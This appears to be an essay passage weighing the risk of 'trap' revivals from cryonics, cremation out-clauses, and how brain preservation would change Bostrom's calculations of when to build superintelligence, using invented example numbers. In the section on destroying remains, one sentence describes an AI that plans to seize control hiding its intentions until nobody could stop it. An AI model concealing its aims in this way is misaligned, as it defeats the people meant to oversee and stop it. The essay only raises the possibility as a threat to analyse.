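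Alexey Turchin thinks refusing preservation could backfire. Suppose a woman turns down cryonics and says she doesn't want to be resurrected by other means, such as a simulation based on records of her life. An AI that respected her wishes would leave her dead. She would return only in worlds where the AI ignored her wishes, and many of those would be full of suffering. Her refusal would therefore increase the share of her resurrections that are hostile.

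The total falls even though the share rises. Turchin's own illustration has a million possible timelines. The woman returns in 1,000 of them, and 700 of those are hostile. The table adds an invented row for what would happen if she signed up for cryonics.

| Out of a million timelines | Good revivals | Traps | Traps as a share of revivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs up | 50,300 | 1,200 | 2.3% |
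| She refuses | 300 | 700 | 70% |

If she refuses, traps make up a share of her revivals 30 times as large, but there are 500 fewer of them. Turchin says only the share matters. He argues that caring about the total would justify absurd behaviour, such as deliberately forgetting things to merge with one's copies in other worlds.

His opponent in the discussion offered a counterexample in which a person is about to suffer at an intensity of 5,000 for ten minutes and then die. Adding ten trillion years of suffering at an intensity of 4,999 before death would lower the average intensity, but it would be a far worse fate. The calculation should also include futures in which a person stays dead. Those futures contain no suffering, so leaving them out makes refusal look more dangerous than it is.

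Turchin is still right that refusing preservation would not bring the chance of a trap down to zero if an AI could rebuild people from records, so only the added chance counts against signing up. In the table, signing up raises the chance of a trap by 0.05 percentage points (500 in a million) and the chance of a good revival by 5 percentage points.

### How bad a trap would have to be

Let p be the chance that signing up adds of a good revival, and G the value of that revival. Let q be the chance it adds of a trap, and L how bad the trap would be. If staying dead counts as zero and the price of preservation is c, a person who wants the best result on average should sign up if

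> pG > qL + c

If the chance of a good revival (p) is 5% and the chance of a trap (q) is 0.05%, then signing up is worthwhile, ignoring the price, unless a trap is more than 100 times as bad as a good revival is good.

The price of preservation lowers that limit. The table assumes that a person would value a guaranteed good revival at $10 million. It uses Sparks Brain Preservation's $45,000 fee and the two prices Harms reports for Nectome, which were $250,000 normally and $100,000 for people who bought before the end of April 2026.

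| Price | Trap must be this many times as bad as a good revival is good |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 100 |
| $45,000 | 91 |
| $100,000 | 80 |
| $250,000 | 50 |

If the value were $2 million instead of $10 million, even the $100,000 price would cancel the expected benefit, and the possibility of a trap would not affect the decision.

No evidence supports 0.05% or any other value of q, but the invented example gives a rough idea of how q could reach that level. In that example, the chance of revival by a misaligned AI was about 0.11%, so q would be about 0.05% if half of those revivals were traps. The chance of revival in the good AI future was about 13%. If 1% of those revivals went badly wrong, through botched attempts or an AI that was only nearly aligned, they would add 0.13 percentage points to q. Ignoring the price, the limit would then fall from about 250 to about 74. A small failure rate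 among revivals in the good AI future could therefore matter more than anything misaligned AIs do.

Someone who expects a good revival to last 2,000 years might think a trap could be 100 times as bad as that revival is good. Story's virtual world lasts 250 times as long, so it would reach that ratio if each tedious year were 40% as bad as a good year is good. The scientist's thousand years of delirium last half as long as the good revival, so each of those years would have to be 200 times as bad as a good year is good. But if computers can run an unhappy mind at 10,000 times normal speed, they can do the same for a happy one, which would make good revivals much longer too.

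The calculation breaks down if there is no limit to how bad a trap can be. An infinitely bad trap outweighs any finite benefit, however small q is. But if the benefit is infinite as well, as Shaw comes close to saying, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Finite but unlimited values aren't much better, because the answer then depends on how extreme a scenario someone has imagined. Story's virtual world ran at 1,000 times normal speed in the 2022 version and 10,000 times in the 2024 version, which made the trap ten times as long without any new evidence.

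One participant in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* dismissed such scenarios as being at "the noise level", along with fairy tales coming true, and refused to give them a number, which in practice sets q to zero. This is a reasonable way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision, but the same rule has to apply to p. A sceptic who puts revival itself at the noise level could dismiss cryonics for the same reason.

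Another solution is to cap the values. Leaving the price aside, someone who thinks no fate could be more than ten times as bad as a good revival is good would sign up unless q were above 0.5%.

Risk aversion, by contrast, weakens the case for cryonics. A person who gives losses ten times the weight of gains should replace qL with 10qL, which reduces the limit from 100 to 10. Under the most cautious rule, which compares choices only by their worst possible results, any extra chance of a trap is enough to reject cryonics. But McKenzie's objection applies fully to this rule, because it would also count against treating a curable disease, since a patient who recovers might live to meet the same AI.

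### Instructions to destroy the remains

Preserved people can't respond to danger, but they can leave instructions beforehand. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* began with a proposal for an "out-clause", in which people list the events that should end their preservation, such as the imminent arrival of a misaligned AI or the advance of a malevolent dictator's army. Nectome's offer to cremate clients before it loses custody of them reportedly also covers other events they choose. In its experience, about half of people want cremation under some condition, and the other half want to stay preserved no matter what. The company hopes this will leave its clients exposed only to the very sudden disasters that also threaten living people.

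Somebody has to notice the event and act on it. The Alcor member who debated with annabelle thought that instructions of this kind were probably non-standard, and wouldn't trust a cryonics company to carry them out without personally knowing a competent employee who had taken responsibility for it. That employee may have left or died long before the event. Harms, who wants Nectome to succeed and bought two of its discount cards, gave it a 40% chance of collapsing over the next half-century even without disruption from AI. The remains might then go to relatives, another cryonics organisation or a tomb in the permafrost. Relatives might be unwilling to burn them, and a tomb would have no staff to notice the event.

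The staff may also have too little time to destroy the bodies. A cremation takes roughly two hours, so a single furnace would need about six weeks to cremate 500 bodies. An AI that planned to seize control would have a strong reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. A new law might also forbid the staff to destroy any of the bodies, or the staff might misread instructions written a century earlier.

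False alarms are the other problem. Cremation is final, so every mistaken one destroys a chance of a good revival. Suppose the instructions prevent a fraction d of traps but also destroy a fraction f of good revivals. They are worth leaving only if

> dqL > fpG

If p is 5% and q is 0.05%, instructions that prevent 30% of traps and 5% of good revivals are worthwhile for anyone who thinks a trap is more than about 17 times as bad as a good revival is good. They also raise the ratio above which signing up is not worthwhile from 100 to about 136, so some people who would otherwise refuse might sign up. If the instructions prevent 10% of traps but 20% of good revivals, that limit falls to about 89, and anyone still willing to sign up would do better without them. In general, the instructions help somebody who would sign up anyway only if they prevent a larger share of traps than of good revivals.

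That standard is hard to meet. A war or a coup gives some warning, but a botched revival doesn't, and an almost aligned AI would look like a success until it was too late. Some obvious triggers would also go off in futures where revival would go well. In the invented example, instructions to cremate when superintelligence arrives would remove nearly all the chance of a good revival, because that chance came from the future in which AI goes well.

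One participant in the out-clause discussion recommended asking for a delay instead of cremation. If the world looks bad, a preserved person can stay in storage until it improves. If it never does, most likely everyone forgets about them and they thaw. A delay keeps the probability of revival higher than cremation would, but it leaves the remains within reach of whoever takes over.

Preserved people can also leave instructions about their revival. They could ask to be revived only after others have come back in good health, and to keep the right to end their lives or go back into storage. A sadist would ignore these instructions, but they could protect someone from an impatient scientist, or from a kind society that bans suicide without considering what the ban would mean for a revived person.

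## What preservation implies for how fast to build superintelligence

The option of preserving people may affect when superintelligence should be built. A cure that arrives next year won't help anyone who dies today, so some people conclude that every delay in building superintelligence means more deaths. If the dying could be preserved and later revived, fewer people would be permanently lost because of a delay.

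### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk from AI would be worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. He leaves out future generations and "arcane" considerations such as whether we live in a simulation. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

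His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

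The general version allows for changes in the quality of life:

> x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. When a reader complained that 1,400 looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

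Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom defines x as the expected share of people killed. Under that definition, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the other 4% their 1,400 years would pass the test, though most people would find it monstrous. The model also leaves out much of what living people care about, including whether humanity continues after them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

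Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that he wouldn't defend considering only existing people as the correct moral view. In the preface to the online version, he also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, but a figure like 97% is easy to quote without those warnings.

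### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom then allows for a delay in which researchers make AI safer. He assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but some people die who would have benefited from a launch. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

> t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

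If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. With a starting risk of 30%, waiting isn't worthwhile if research cuts the risk by 1% of its current level each year. The best delay is about 4.5 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 1.5 years if the cut is 90% a year. Waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and needn't last long when progress is very fast.

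In more elaborate versions, Bostrom gives less weight to distant years and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the best pause in these versions often comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years.

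The simple delay model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is roughly 0.75% of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

This matters for real proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Over those 14 years, about 30% of people would die at the death rate Bostrom uses, compared with about 10% at today's rate.

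### If the dying could be preserved

Bostrom considers what would happen if fewer people died while waiting. He writes that if everyone became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Waiting that long would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He has medical progress in mind, and a reader asked why the paper never mentions brain preservation.

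In August 2026 the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who worked on the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians, made that argument in the essay "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction". He argued that if dying people could be preserved until medicine could restore them, society would have less reason to gamble on dangerous AI in the hope of quick cures. The Cryonics Society describes the essay as speculative commentary, not a research result.

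Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares. He advises anyone who wants to rush AI for their own immortality to sign up for preservation, which he thinks offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence.

Choosing between rushing to build superintelligence and relying on preservation is easy for Yudkowsky, who expects a rushed launch to kill everyone. It is harder for someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of making them immortal and preservation only a 10% chance. The 20% includes the chance that good AI would arrive in their lifetime without a rush. If that chance is 15%, hurrying adds five percentage points, which is less than preservation offers.

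The people making this argument have an interest in preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston published his essay in *Preserving Hope*, the Brain Preservation Foundation's official newsletter, which he writes. The foundation's *BPF Advisory Board* lists him as an adviser, and he has written a book on why society should abolish death. Max Harms, who makes a related argument, is a Nectome customer. Nectome also paid for at least one of the essays that defended preservation in 2026 on the assumption that advanced AI may be near. These interests are a reason to be careful with these advocates' estimates of how well preservation works, but they don't make the reasoning wrong, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

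Preservation can be added to Bostrom's delay model by assuming that a share s of the people who die while waiting can be revived if the launch goes well. With a starting risk of 30% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay changes as follows.

| Share of the dying who are preserved and later revived | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 5.0 years |
| 25% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 11.8 years |

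If only a small share of the people who die could be revived, the best time to launch changes little. If all of them could be revived, it would never be best in this simple model to launch while the risk was still falling. In Bostrom's fuller models, it would probably still be best to launch eventually, because people may prefer to have a better life sooner. When he cut the death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400 in one of those models, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically.

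The benefit of preservation would also go to the people who lose most from a delay. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since they are less likely to survive a wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours hurrying. Reliable preservation would weaken that argument, though it would not help people who are poor or in pain but not close to death.

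### Launch now or wait

A simpler case, again with invented numbers, shows how much preservation would have to achieve. Suppose people can launch superintelligence now with a 30% risk of killing everyone, or wait until the risk is 10%, by which time 30% of those now alive will have died. Without preservation, a person has a 70% chance of reaching the good future if the launch happens now and a 63% chance (0.7 × 0.9) if it happens later, so launching now is better.

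If a share s of those who die can be preserved and later revived, waiting is better when

> (0.7 + 0.3s) × 0.9 > 0.7, which means s > 26%

Reviving preserved people depends on the later launch going well, so the 0.9 applies to them too, and s should leave out the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The 26% is sensitive to how much safer AI becomes during the wait.

| Risk after waiting | Chance of reaching the good future without preservation | Share of the dying who must be preserved and revived |
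|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 63% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% | 58% |
| 30% | 49% | 100% |

If waiting doesn't make AI safer, preservation can at best offset the deaths that waiting causes. So anyone who cites preservation as a reason to slow down also needs grounds to think people would use the time to make AI safer.

The result is just as sensitive to the number of deaths. At the present death rate, about 10% of people would die during a 14-year wait. The chance of reaching the good future would then be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so waiting would beat launching now even without preservation. With these risks, preservation affects the choice only if more than 22% of people die first, which would take more than twenty years at present rates.

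The example also counts only people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would choose to wait, for a 90% chance rather than a 70% chance, whether or not anyone was preserved. Preservation matters most to people who share Bostrom's focus on the living and expect a long delay.

### How many people would have to be preserved

The share s is the proportion of dying people who are preserved, multiplied by each preserved person's chance of revival if the launch goes well. In the invented example used for revival estimates, that chance was about 26% in the good AI future. This happens to be almost exactly the value of s needed here, so practically everyone who died would have to be preserved. If preservation were certain to save the information in the brain, the chance would rise to about 65%, and preserving 40% of the dying would be enough.

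That would still be about 25 million people a year. Harms estimates that fewer than 50 people a year enter storage worldwide, which is less than one death in a million. Nectome's founder hopes to preserve thousands of people a year within a few years, but Harms thinks the company probably won't do so even by 2040. Even 5,000 a year would be fewer than one death in ten thousand.

Bostrom made much the same point when readers raised cryonics. He agreed that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the timeline that is best for existing people, and thought there was a decent chance that the technology had been good enough for decades. Yet hardly anyone uses it. He called the social obstacles formidable and said preservation is less attractive because it interrupts a person's life and relationships. He expected people to be more willing to accept drugs that slow ageing, though progress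 on those has been slow.

Price and timing are also obstacles. At the $45,000 that Sparks Brain Preservation charges, preserving 25 million people a year would cost about $1.1 trillion, though the procedure would presumably get cheaper at that scale. High-quality preservation also has to begin within minutes of death. Harms estimates that, if cost weren't a constraint, perhaps three-quarters of Americans could in theory arrange this through medical aid in dying. Many other countries don't allow it, and it can't help people who die suddenly.

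Preservation may not need wide uptake to slow the development of superintelligence if it changes the minds of a few powerful people. Harms worries that an AI company's chief executive whose child got cancer, or a national leader who took AI seriously and received a terminal diagnosis, might race towards superintelligence as their only hope. Preservation would offer them another one.

Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death is the main motive of the people who run the leading AI companies. Most of them are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life, so he finds money and power more plausible motives. But he thinks "people are dying" is more acceptable to say in public than "we want to control the technology", and he hopes preservation would make that argument less persuasive. At present uptake, preservation can't weaken the argument much, because nearly everyone who dies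 during a delay is still lost.

A person can sincerely expect AI to cure ageing and still doubt that cryonics works. The unpopularity of cryonics is therefore not enough to conclude, as some people do, that few advocates of building superintelligence quickly really care about saving the dying.

If preservation did become common, it could also make a pause harder to end. Bostrom warns that a pause could turn into a permanent ban, partly because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. The old and the sick have the strongest reason to object, but they couldn't do so from storage. Each delay would also add to the risk that their storage failed before anyone could revive them.
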